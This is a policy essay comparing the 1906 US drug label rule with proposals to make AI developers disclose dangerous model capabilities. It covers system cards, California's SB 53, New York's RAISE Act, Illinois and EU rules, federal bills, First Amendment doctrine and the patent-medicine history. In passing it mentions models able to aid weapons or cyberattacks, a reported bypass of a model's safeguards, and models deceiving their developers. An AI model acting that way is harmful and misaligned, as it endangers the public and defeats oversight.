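# The 1906 drug label rule as a model for disclosing dangerous AI capabilities

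## The 1906 label rule and AI system cards

The US Food and Drugs Act of June 30, 1906 (the 1906 Act, also called the Pure Food and Drug Act or the Wiley Act) required drug makers to state on the label how much of certain substances, including morphine, cocaine and alcohol, a medicine contained. The Act did not ban these drugs or limit the dose. Could a law similarly require developers of artificial intelligence (AI) models to name the dangerous things they know a model can do?

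The comparison is appealing partly because a label rule requires so little of the government. The 1906 Act relied on regulating labels, not on approving drugs before sale, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's history page *The 1906 Food and Drugs Act and Its Enforcement*. Firms did not have to submit anything to officials before they sold a drug, according to *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006). To enforce the list, officials had to find out what was in the bottle and compare it with the label, but they did not have to decide whether the medicine was any good. A similar rule for AI would leave aside the much harder question of whether a company should release a model at all.

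### The patent medicine trade

A patent medicine was a branded remedy that a firm sold directly to the public, usually with a secret formula and, despite the name, usually without a patent. Junod's *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials* reports that patent medicines made up 28 percent of marketed drugs in 1880 and 72 percent of drug sales by 1900. The two percentages measure slightly different things, but the upward trend is clear enough. The 1900 census valued a year's production at $59,611,355, according to Muckraker Farm's *The Patent Medicine Conspiracy Against Freedom of the Press* (1905). Adams (1905) estimated in *The Great American Fraud*, a series in the magazine Collier's Weekly, that Americans would spend about $75 million on patent medicines that year.

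Buyers had little way of knowing what was in their medicines. Janssen (1981) recounts in *The Story of the Laws Behind the Labels* that firms sold medicines containing opium, morphine, heroin and cocaine without restriction, and that the labels gave no hint of it. Adams described opium and cocaine as the hidden basis of cough remedies, soothing syrups and catarrh powders. Headache powders relied on acetanilid, a painkiller that could stop the heart. More than two years before Adams wrote, chemists at New York City's Health Department had found dangerous quantities of cocaine in several catarrh powders, but the department had never published the analyses.

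Patent medicine makers had fought label laws for years. F. J. Cheney, who owned Hall's Catarrh Cure, printed a clause in red on his advertising contracts that made them void if hostile legislation passed, and many large firms copied him. The makers were then the largest advertisers in the country, so newspapers had a good reason to oppose any bill that would force them to publish formulas or name drugs on the label. When North Dakota passed a label law anyway, the makers' trade association resolved that its members should not sell goods in the state.

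### Section 8, clause by clause

U.S. Congress' *Pure Food Act* (1906) regulates labels by defining "misbranded" in Section 8 and making it a crime, in other sections, to deal in misbranded goods. It never directly requires anyone to print a label. Section 1 covers manufacture in the federal Territories and the District of Columbia. Section 2 covers shipment across state lines and national borders, along with sales in the District and the Territories. The Act did not cover a remedy that a druggist mixed and sold within a single state.

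Section 8 opens with a general rule that a food or drug is misbranded if its package or label bears "any statement, design, or device" about the product or its ingredients that is "false or misleading in any particular". The rule therefore covered pictures as well as words, and it also covered false claims about the state or country of manufacture. It did not cover newspaper advertisements, so a firm could still print claims there that it could no longer print on the bottle. The Supreme Court narrowed the rule further in 1911, when it held that the ban reached false claims about a drug's identity and ingredients but not false promises of a cure.

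Two more provisions apply to drugs. Under the first, a drug is misbranded if it imitates another article or is offered for sale under another article's name. The second is mainly about refilled packages, but it ends with the famous list of substances. Under it, a drug is misbranded if someone has replaced the package's original contents, or if the label does not give the "quantity or proportion" of each listed substance in the package. The list covers alcohol, morphine, opium, cocaine, heroin, alpha or beta eucaine (synthetic anaesthetics designed to resemble cocaine), chloroform, cannabis indica, chloral hydrate (a common sedative) and acetanilid, which the Act spells "acetanilide". Neal Museum's *Drug Regulation in the United States Part I* (2024) gives the example of Mrs. Winslow's Soothing Syrup, a remedy for teething infants, whose makers now had to put morphine and alcohol on the label.

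The clause sets no minimum amount. North Dakota had required a statement about alcohol only above 5 percent, but the federal duty applied to "any alcohol". The maker could state either a quantity, such as the number of grains in the bottle, or a proportion, such as a percentage. The duty applied whenever the substance was present in the package, and section 8 does not mention what the maker knew or intended. The statement had to be on the label itself, where a buyer could read it before taking the drug, so a pamphlet or a filing with an official was not enough.

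The list ends with the derivative clause, which extends the duty to "any derivative or preparation of any such substances contained therein". Without it, a maker could have altered morphine slightly, or mixed opium into a tincture, and denied that the product contained anything on the list. Some of the separately listed substances are already chemically related, since morphine comes from opium and heroin comes from morphine. The Supreme Court later considered how broadly to read the word "derivative" in a case about Antikamnia, a headache remedy.

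The Act's list for food has the same entries as its list for drugs, except for alcohol. The Act counts drink as food, so including alcohol would have required every bottle of beer and whiskey to declare it on the label. That may be why Congress left it out (Janssen names whiskey distillers among the bill's strenuous opponents). Under section 7, candy that contained any liquor or narcotic drug was adulterated, even if it was honestly labeled. Congress could ban an ingredient outright when it wanted to, but for medicines it chose to require a label.

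### What the provision does not contain

Modern accounts often describe the list as one of addictive or dangerous substances. In *Palatable Poisons*, an exhibit at Duke University, Dai uses the phrase "addictive or dangerous ingredients". FDA's history page refers to "eleven dangerous ingredients", and Junod puts "dangerous ingredients" in quotation marks after "so-called". Section 8 uses neither adjective. The word "addictive" appears nowhere in the Act, and "dangerous" appears only once, in section 11, which let officials turn away imports that were "dangerous to the health of the people of the United States". A marginal note in the official printing reads "Failure to state narcotics, etc., used", though "narcotics" describes acetanilid poorly.

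The description is older than the Act, though. In 1905, Adams was already writing about bills that would make firms "print on the labels the dangerous drugs contained in the medicine". It fairly describes what campaigners wanted, but not how the rule worked. Under a law about "dangerous ingredients", a firm, an official or a judge has to decide each time whether an ingredient is dangerous. Section 8 lists substances by name and gives no criterion for including them, so a chemist could usually determine whether the label had left one out.

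The law lists ten substances if "alpha or beta eucaine" is counted as one entry and eleven if it is counted as two. FDA's page and Junod both give eleven. The difference has no legal effect, because a drug containing either eucaine had to carry the statement.

The Act had no separate clause against naming a listed substance that the product did not contain, although some summaries say it did. Claiming that a syrup contained morphine when it did not was a false statement about the ingredients, which the general rule at the start of section 8 already prohibited. The same rule prohibited denying the presence of morphine in a product that contained it. A maker whose product contained no morphine did not have to mention it.

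The Act also did not require a full list of ingredients. Dai mentions arsenic and mercury among the frequent contents of patent medicines, but neither is in section 8, so a maker could generally leave both off the label. If a firm sold a drug under a name in the United States Pharmacopoeia or the National Formulary, the two standard reference works, and the drug differed from the published standard, the container had to state plainly what its own standard was. Otherwise, makers could keep their formulas secret except for the listed substances. A proviso protected the trade formulas of proprietary foods, so long as the food had no unwholesome additive and secrecy did not hide adulteration or misbranding. Medicine makers got no such proviso, but no clause forced them to publish a formula either. W. A. Talbot, the retiring president of the medicine makers' association, had told its convention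 that law-makers did not want the trade's secrets, and he turned out to be right about most of what their medicines contained.

### System cards and their vocabulary

An AI counterpart to the drug label would have to describe a very different product: a general-purpose model, which can do many kinds of task, including tasks its developer never specified. The same model might draft a contract, teach algebra and look for flaws in a bank's software. A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could cause or enable severe harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon. Often a person would use the model to cause the harm. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, the AI developer Anthropic treats its model Claude Mythos 5.1 as able to give significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds who want to make known chemical or biological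 weapons.

The closest equivalent to a drug label is the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to describe its abilities, tests, risks and safeguards. Shorter versions are called model cards, a format that dates from a 2019 proposal, as Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) note in *Model Cards Revisited*, but the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and its twin Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long, according to one of its reviewers in *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. Developers also revise their cards after release, whereas a drug maker could not change the label on a bottle it had already sold. Disclosure laws from 2025 and 2026 now bind some developers, but the cards have developed without a common format. Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprints of Trust*, looked at what the large companies publish and warned that the lack of a standard structure would confuse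 anyone trying to compare products.

For an example of what a card reports, take the one that OpenAI (2026) published for its model GPT-6 Astra, which it released on September 3, 2026. The opening section states that Astra is the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. That level comes from OpenAI's own rulebook, the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* sets out two ways for a model to reach it:

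- The model can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them, of every degree of severity, without human intervention.
- The model can devise a new kind of attack on a well-defended target and carry it out from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

This disclosure is fairly close to the word "morphine" on a bottle, because it names the hazard early in the document and in terms a non-specialist can follow. The big difference is that Congress fixed the 1906 list of names, which bound every maker, whereas OpenAI wrote its own category, threshold and finding. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described their cyber capabilities as the strongest overall of any model the company had released, which a reader can't convert into OpenAI's levels.

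OpenAI also attached a condition in its *Safety overview* (2026), writing that Astra can do these things "with the right tools and access". Test results depend on elicitation, the field's word for the prompts, tools, extra training and computing time that testers use to find out what a model can do. A chemist could measure the alcohol in a tonic without any such steps, but a tester who gives a model few tools and little time may miss a capability that a more determined user would find later.

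Safeguards are measures in or around a model, such as refusals, filters and access limits, that stop users from reaching a capability the model may still have. Anthropic's *System Card* of June 9, 2026, covers one model under two names. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards that block work in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and gave Claude Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted, to a small number of trusted partners. In Fable 5, filters flag dangerous requests and pass them to a weaker model, which leaves more than 95 percent of sessions unaffected, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Should a label for Fable 5 state what the underlying model can do, or what an ordinary customer can get it to do? The makers of soothing syrup didn't face this choice, because anyone who opened the bottle could get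 the morphine.

A law modeled on the 1906 rule would need equivalents of its list of names, stated quantity, derivative clause, and ban on false statements, and of the testing and penalties that enforced them. Lawmakers would also need some reason to expect that disclosure changes what buyers and makers do.

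## What AI developers must disclose today

No US federal law requires AI developers in general to tell the public about a dangerous new capability. Merken and Scarcella (2026) reviewed the existing rules for Reuters in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* and found no broad duty to disclose alarming capabilities or deceptive behavior that has not yet caused concrete harm.

General business law covers some cases. A public company must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. Every state requires notice when certain kinds of personal data leak. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, could pursue a developer that hid known dangers or made inaccurate claims about its safeguards. But suppose a company's own tests show that a model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, and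 no data has leaked or person been harmed. According to Merken and Scarcella, a company in roughly that position may have no clear obligation to publish anything.

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law aimed at this gap, and the European Union has its own rules. Together they require extensive documentation, but none clearly requires a developer to tell the public that a particular model has a particular dangerous capability, though the state laws go some way toward requiring it.

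### California's SB 53

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophic harms from the largest models, and convened a working group to propose an alternative. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the bill that followed, SB 53, as much narrower and "very light-touch", relying on transparency to keep developers accountable. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

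California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. Most of the law's duties fall only on *large* frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The definition of a frontier model does not depend on what the model can do, so a smaller model with a serious hazard falls outside the law. In the bill's findings, lawmakers acknowledged that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future, and that the state may then need more legislation.

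A large frontier developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" on its website describing how it approaches ten topics, including the security of unreleased models, the use of outside evaluators, and its thresholds for deciding whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk (roughly, mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage caused in one of a few named ways). The company chooses the thresholds. It must follow its framework, but it may rewrite the framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that this sets no minimum for what a company must commit to. The campaign group wanted federal agencies to have the power to write and enforce standards.

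The framework covers all of a company's frontier models at once. The document closest to a label is the "transparency report", which every frontier developer must publish before or at the moment it releases a new model or a substantially modified one. For a smaller frontier developer the report has seven items:

- the developer's website
- a way for people to contact the developer
- the release date
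- the languages the model supports
- the kinds of output it produces
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions on its use

A company could fill in all seven items without mentioning any hazards. A large frontier developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments for the model, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps it took to follow its framework. It can meet this legal duty by putting all of this in a system card.

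The California Legislature's list of what the report must contain does not include capabilities, although Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says the report summarizes "the model's capabilities". Requiring that summary would make SB 53 much closer to the 1906 rule. The word "capabilities" appears elsewhere in the law, in the findings, where the Legislature hopes for greater public awareness of what frontier models can do, and in the framework's item on thresholds.

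Developers don't have to publish reports on models they use only internally. Large developers must instead send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic-risk assessment of these models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. Both the summaries and the incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Starting in 2027, the public will get an annual digest of incidents with the names removed.

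A developer may redact the documents it publishes where necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Under the 1906 rule, a drug maker could not leave morphine off the label by claiming it was a trade secret.

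### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature had passed a tougher bill in June 2025. Americans for Responsible Innovation said it would have barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. The governor signed the bill that December after negotiating a rewrite, and signed the rewrite on March 27, 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the earlier version. It drops the duty to hold back a dangerous model and repeats California's definitions, transparency report and redaction clause almost word for word. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

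New York's rules differ from California's in some ways. A large developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic in its framework, whereas California's developers describe how they "approach" it. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. They can set their own schedule for internal-use summaries only if a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services agrees. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with that office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and renew it at least every two years. The statement covers corporate matters: business names, addresses, major owners and contact people.

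Section 1429 is more interesting for a label rule because it lets the office "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. Its examples are fairly modest, such as information after an incident, but the New York State Senate wrote that they are not the limit. A determined official might use this power to make developers name specific capabilities. Developers would surely object that permission to "consider" a requirement is not permission to impose one.

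Illinois followed with its own law on July 6, 2026. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, treats it as the third in what looks like a deliberately coordinated set of laws. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the statute closely resembles the other two but also requires an outside audit. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and commission an audit start a year later.

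The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets no separate start date for the transparency report, so that duty presumably begins when the law takes effect in 2027. But a large developer's report must summarize risk assessments made under its framework, and Illinois will not require a framework until 2028. The gap should matter little in practice, because California already requires a framework from the same companies.

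Illinois also calls for the risk summaries to be in a machine-readable format, "to facilitate verification of model claims". Software could then collect and compare summaries from different companies, which is hard to do with today's system cards. But the Illinois General Assembly did not prescribe any fields, so two companies' files may have none in common.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, covers a wider group, because Article 53 applies to providers of general-purpose models whatever their revenue. They must write technical documentation, including the results of evaluations, and give it to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. They must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its "capabilities and limitations", subject to protection for trade secrets. Providers of open-source models are exempt from both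 duties unless the model poses systemic risk. Under Article 53, the public gets a summary of the content used for training, which is closer to a list of raw materials than to a hazard label.

Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties under Article 55, including testing the model, assessing and reducing the risks, and reporting serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers must notify the European Commission, which must publish a list of such models. Readers can learn from the list that a model is in this class, but not whether the concern is pathogens or hacking.

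The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, provides the detail. Signing is voluntary and gives companies a recognized way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter commits signatories to send the regulator, the AI Office, a Model Report for each model with systemic risk. The report describes the model's capabilities and tendencies and explains why the company considers the risks acceptable. Of all the documents in these four regimes, it comes closest to a full account of what a dangerous model can do. Signatories promise to publish a summary only "if and insofar as is necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

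| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and Code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Same thresholds | Same thresholds | Providers of general-purpose models; more duties for systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
| To the public | Framework; transparency report | Framework; transparency report | Framework; transparency report; redacted audit report | Training-content summary; under the Code, risk summaries where necessary |
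| To an authority | Internal-use risk summaries; incidents within 15 days | Internal-use risk summaries; incidents within 72 hours; ownership statement | Internal-use risk summaries; incidents within 72 hours; ownership statement | Technical documentation on request; serious incidents; under the Code, Model Report |
| May be left out of public documents | Trade secrets; matters of cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Same | Same | Under the Code, sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards |
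| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits January 1, 2028 | August 2, 2025; Commission fines possible from August 2, 2026 |

### What a developer has to say about one model

Suppose a large developer's tests show that a new model could guide a biology graduate through growing a known pathogen. The company plans to release the model in California with filters that should block such requests. What must it publish?

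Its transparency report has to summarize the results of its catastrophic-risk assessments. One summary might state that the model crossed the company's threshold for biological weapons and that the company therefore added filters. Another might state that the company assessed biological risk under its framework and found the remaining risk acceptable. Both summarize results, and both could be true. Only one of them tells the reader what the model can do, and SB 53 does not specify which kind of summary a developer owes. (A misleading statement about catastrophic risk would break the law, but a vague one isn't necessarily misleading.)

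The difficulty comes from regulating *risk*. A risk assessment accounts for filters, access limits and the likelihood that anyone will try to cause harm, so a very capable model can still be assessed as low risk. The 1906 rule, by contrast, required the maker to state how much morphine was in the bottle, however safe the maker thought the dose was. The state laws also exclude from "catastrophic risk" any information that is already publicly accessible in substantially similar form, so a developer could argue that some of the model's help with pathogens doesn't count.

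SB 53 has more force where a company has already committed itself to definite categories, such as OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyber capability. A large developer that adopts such a category must apply it, because the law requires compliance with the company's own framework, and must summarize the result at release. The law therefore creates an indirect duty to name a capability, since the state enforces the list that the company writes. A competitor with looser categories can meet the same requirements with less specific statements.

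Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defend this division of labor. Their report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argues that AI changes too fast for lawmakers to fix good practice in advance, while waiting could leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence: companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own practices and disclose what supports them, and government bodies get power to check. This is a good argument against writing detailed safety rules into a statute. It works less well against a duty to state test results, since stated results are exactly the kind of evidence the law is supposed to generate. Ziosi and colleagues themselves treat the level of detail in frameworks as an open question for California to settle. (One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and another now works at the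 state office that receives the companies' filings.)

California can do little to tighten the rule without a new statute. From 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions of frontier models and developers, not to the contents of the report.

None of the three states requires a company to publicly disclose a capability it finds in a model it never releases. The finding also doesn't count as a critical safety incident, because that term requires actual harm or a model that deceives its developer outside a test designed to provoke deception. At most, the finding would appear in a confidential summary about internal use.

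### Federal bills and the White House order

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI. Congress has moved more slowly. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft in June 2026 that would have overridden state laws for three years. On July 23 Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors. Its main requirements, which vary with the size of the developer, are model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).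 The bill would thus have made a version of the system card mandatory under federal law. Committees cleared 11 AI bills that summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

By early December the three main proposals were a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff, and the SAFE AI Act, which was still a discussion draft. None had become law. The news site Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. They would also leave stronger state laws in place, a considerable retreat from the June draft.

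The MONITOR Act would also require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties.

A 1906-style label rule would be milder than any of these, because officials could not use it to block a model for being dangerous. Approval before release is closer to the 1938 drug law, which required a firm to show the government that a new drug was safe before selling it. If Congress passes an approval system, a public statement of capabilities might still be useful to buyers, but it would no longer be the main protection.

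The executive branch has meanwhile acted without a statute. The White House's 2026 executive order on frontier AI set up a voluntary process for evaluating models and states that it is not intended to create a licensing requirement. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the process has become one anyway. When Anthropic widened access to its Fable and Mythos models, the White House used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States. Anthropic found the ban too complicated to enforce user by user and shut the models down for weeks. It later brought Fable back with tighter limits.

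The Cato Institute opposes approval systems in general, and its most useful complaint about this one is that the public got too little information. The public learned from the press that another private company had reported a way around Fable's safeguards, and the government's case rested on verbal evidence, with no published expert evaluation. Cato writes that "no one knows what made them too dangerous to release". Officials apparently acted on a belief about what a model could do, but customers who lost access to it never received a statement of that belief. A disclosure rule would have given people a specific claim to debate, though it would not have settled whether the shutdown was justified.

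### Compelled speech

A law that requires a company to publish a statement must also comply with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to suppress it. Congress did not have to worry about this when it regulated labels in 1906. As late as 1942, the Supreme Court held that the Constitution did not protect purely commercial advertising, and it reversed that position only in 1976.

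The leading case on compelled factual disclosure is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs, and the Supreme Court let the state require him to disclose this. Under the test that grew out of the case, the government may compel a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what it sells if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. Governments can pass this test fairly easily. Courts apply heightened scrutiny to disclosures that fall outside it. At the strictest level, the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and most laws fail.

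Most of the argument is therefore about which test applies. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply the easier test to a California law that made licensed pregnancy centers post a notice about state-funded services, including abortion. It added that it was not questioning the legality of "health and safety warnings long considered permissible" or of disclosures of uncontroversial facts about commercial products. A drug label clearly fits that exception, but it is less clear whether an AI label would.

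California's other disclosure laws have fared poorly in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers the state. Two decisions from 2024 are the most worrying for AI disclosure. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court held that the state probably could not make social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it reached the same conclusion about requiring online services to assess in writing the harm they might do to children. Those assessments went to the attorney general on request and were not for publication, so reporting to an official in confidence does not avoid the problem.

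An earlier case, *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), concerned a cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate. Scientific bodies disagreed about whether glyphosate causes cancer, so the court held that the warning was not purely factual and uncontroversial. In November 2025 the same court temporarily blocked a California law requiring companies to publish reports on their climate-related financial risks, but left in force a companion law on reporting greenhouse gas emissions. The order was interim, so it decides little, but the law left in force is the one that requires companies to report a measured quantity.

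An older California law, which the preamble to SB 53 summarizes, requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data. xAI sued over the law in December 2025, arguing among other things that it compels speech and takes trade secrets without compensation.

A developer challenging a capability label would draw on all of these cases to argue that "dangerous" is an opinion, that experts disagree about how much a model really helps someone build a weapon, and that the state is making the developer denounce its own product. It might add that a long system card is closer to a scientific report than to an advertisement, and so deserves fuller protection. The glyphosate decision strengthens the point about expert disagreement, since test results for AI models depend heavily on how testers elicit the models' capabilities.

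The state would answer that a model is a commercial product and that what it did in a specified test is a fact. Ingredient lists can also embarrass manufacturers, and nobody considers them unconstitutional for that reason. The state could cite *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019), in which the Ninth Circuit upheld a required notice to phone buyers about federal radiation guidelines, largely because each statement in the notice was literally true. The state's interest in preventing mass casualties is also about as strong as a government interest can be.

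The state's case seems stronger if the law is worded like section 8. A report that a model completed a named task under stated conditions looks like a fact about a product, whereas an opinion on the likelihood of catastrophe looks much more like the assessments in *NetChoice*. SB 53 requires assessments of catastrophic risk, so on this view it may be more open to challenge than a rule worded like section 8. Its defenders can reply that a company summarizes its own assessments in its own words, using thresholds it chose, and so has a weaker objection than one forced to recite the government's message.

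The federal government may side with the developers. Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, directed the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws that might compel disclosure in violation of the First Amendment, and the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. KPMG wrote in *State AI Safety Laws* that it was unclear whether the California, New York or Illinois law would face a challenge under the order.

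## Choosing what goes on the list

Some campaigners for drug labels wanted every ingredient on the bottle, while others wanted only certain substances listed. Massachusetts House of Representatives' *1904 House Bill 0939* (1904) would have required patent medicine packages to list their ingredients, and in March 1905 the House spent an afternoon debating another bill to require the contents on every bottle. Some twenty members spoke, according to Muckraker Farm, and one from Salem told of a young woman who had taken a patent medicine for a minor illness and ended up in an institution for inebriates. Measures in other states were narrower. Maine State Legislature's *An Act to provide for the proper labelling of proprietary medicines* (1905) covered only alcohol, opium, chloral and cocaine, and North Dakota's law covered alcohol, morphine and various other poisons.

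The makers fought both kinds of bill as attacks on their secret formulas. F. J. Cheney, who devised the red clause in the advertising contracts, told a Kansas editor that his firm had left North Dakota "because we would not publish our formula". The law did not require this. The Massachusetts State Board of Health had measured 14.75 percent alcohol in his catarrh cure, and if the cure contained none of the other poisons named in the law, Cheney could have complied by printing that figure. In Wisconsin, a state senator proposed a label giving the percentage of various poisons, and the state's press association passed a resolution against printing "the formula". The journalist Mark Sullivan described both episodes in an article that Adams included in the book version of his series.

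A patent protects an invention in exchange for publishing it. Most of the makers had no patent, so they argued that only secrecy stopped rivals from copying their products. Sullivan replied that the recipe hardly mattered to the business. If opium became too expensive, or buyers became too afraid of it, a maker could replace it with any worthless weed and keep selling under the same name. Even if the makers were right, their argument is much stronger against a full list of contents than against a short list of poisons, because a rival can't copy a tonic from its alcohol percentage.

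The Massachusetts bills failed. Cheney had written to nearly every newspaper in the state that he would stop advertising if any of five bills became law, and only the Springfield Republican covered the debate at any length. The state's current law follows the narrower pattern. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 184A* requires the amounts of nine named substances and their derivatives to be printed in capitals of at least eight-point type.

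Congress also chose to list substances by name in section 8, which made labels disclose several of the poisons campaigners complained about most but let makers keep the rest of their recipes secret. Lawmakers had introduced about a hundred food and drug bills over the previous quarter-century, according to *How Chemists Pushed for Consumer Protection* (Swann, 2006). The historian James Harvey Young writes that both houses passed the conference committee's final text the day before President Theodore Roosevelt signed it, along with nearly a hundred other bills.

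### One hazard in three products

In 1907, the rules for alcohol depended on how a firm sold it. A tonic was a drug, so its label had to state the amount of alcohol. Whiskey counted as food, so its label could omit the amount. Chocolates containing alcohol were illegal even if the label disclosed it. Morphine was also banned in candy, but firms had to declare it in ordinary food as well as in tonics.

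Congress did not explain in the Act why it banned liquor and narcotics in confectionery, but the obvious reason is that children buy candy and don't read labels. When Congress replaced the Act in 1938, it kept the ban on alcohol but allowed less than half a percent by volume from flavoring extracts, according to the text posted by the Farm-to-Consumer Legal Defense Fund (2018).

The 1906 Act paired each hazard with a kind of product. This is harder to do for AI, because the same general-purpose model can be used in very different products. A security firm may buy a model because it can break into computers, and would like to know how well it does this. The same skill in a children's homework tutor might call for a ban rather than a label. Today's AI lists attach the same hazards to a frontier model whatever product it is used in.

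### What the list missed

The list did not change for 32 years. David Cavers, a law professor who helped draft the first bill to replace the Act, counted only five amendments to it before that effort began, and none changed the listed substances. Cavers also points out in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* that a separate narcotics law had by then taken over control of most of the drugs on the list, while the public was consuming alarming amounts of newer sedatives that were not on it.

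In 1933 FDA staff built a traveling exhibit of about 100 dangerous, deceptive or worthless products that the agency had no power to remove from sale. A reporter named it the American Chamber of Horrors. FDA's *80 Years of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (2018) describes several products whose hazards the list did not cover:

- Radithor, a drink containing radium, killed the businessman Eben Byers. It was legal because its label accurately called it radioactive water.
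- Nuxated Iron contained nux vomica, which comes from the strychnine plant. At least one boy died after eating nearly a whole bottle.
- Peralga combined barbiturates with the painkiller amidopyrine, and in some people the mixture destroyed white blood cells.

Congress could have added radium or strychnine to the list, but it would have had to pass a law for each one, usually after somebody had died, and it passed none for three decades.

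### Elixir Sulfanilamide

The worst case came in the fall of 1937. Sulfanilamide was a new and effective drug against streptococcal infections, and patients had taken it safely as tablets and powder. That June, according to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the South wanted it as a liquid. The firm's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that it dissolved in diethylene glycol, normally used as an antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavor, appearance and fragrance. The law did not require a toxicity test, so nobody did one, and the firm sent out 633 shipments.

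On October 11, doctors in Tulsa told the American Medical Association that patients taking Elixir Sulfanilamide were dying. The association's chemists analyzed the product. *The Elixir Sulfanilamide-Massengill* (1937), an editorial in a Canadian medical journal, reported that it was about 72 percent diethylene glycol (the solvent) by volume, with 10 percent sulfanilamide (the drug) and some water. The chemists gave rats, rabbits and dogs the solvent alone, the drug alone, the elixir, and a copy made from pure ingredients. They concluded that the solvent had caused the deaths and that the drug had played no appreciable part.

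The victims, many of them children with sore throats, were ill for one to three weeks as their kidneys failed. More than 100 people died in 15 states. Massengill had already telegraphed its customers to return the product but had not told them it could kill, so FDA made the firm send a stronger message. Nearly all of the agency's 239 inspectors and chemists joined the search. They went through thousands of order slips and questioned the firm's 200 salesmen, one of whom talked only after Texas authorities jailed him. In South Carolina, an inspector found a bottle on a dead man's grave, where his family had laid out his medicines, as was the custom. The searchers recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons the firm had made.

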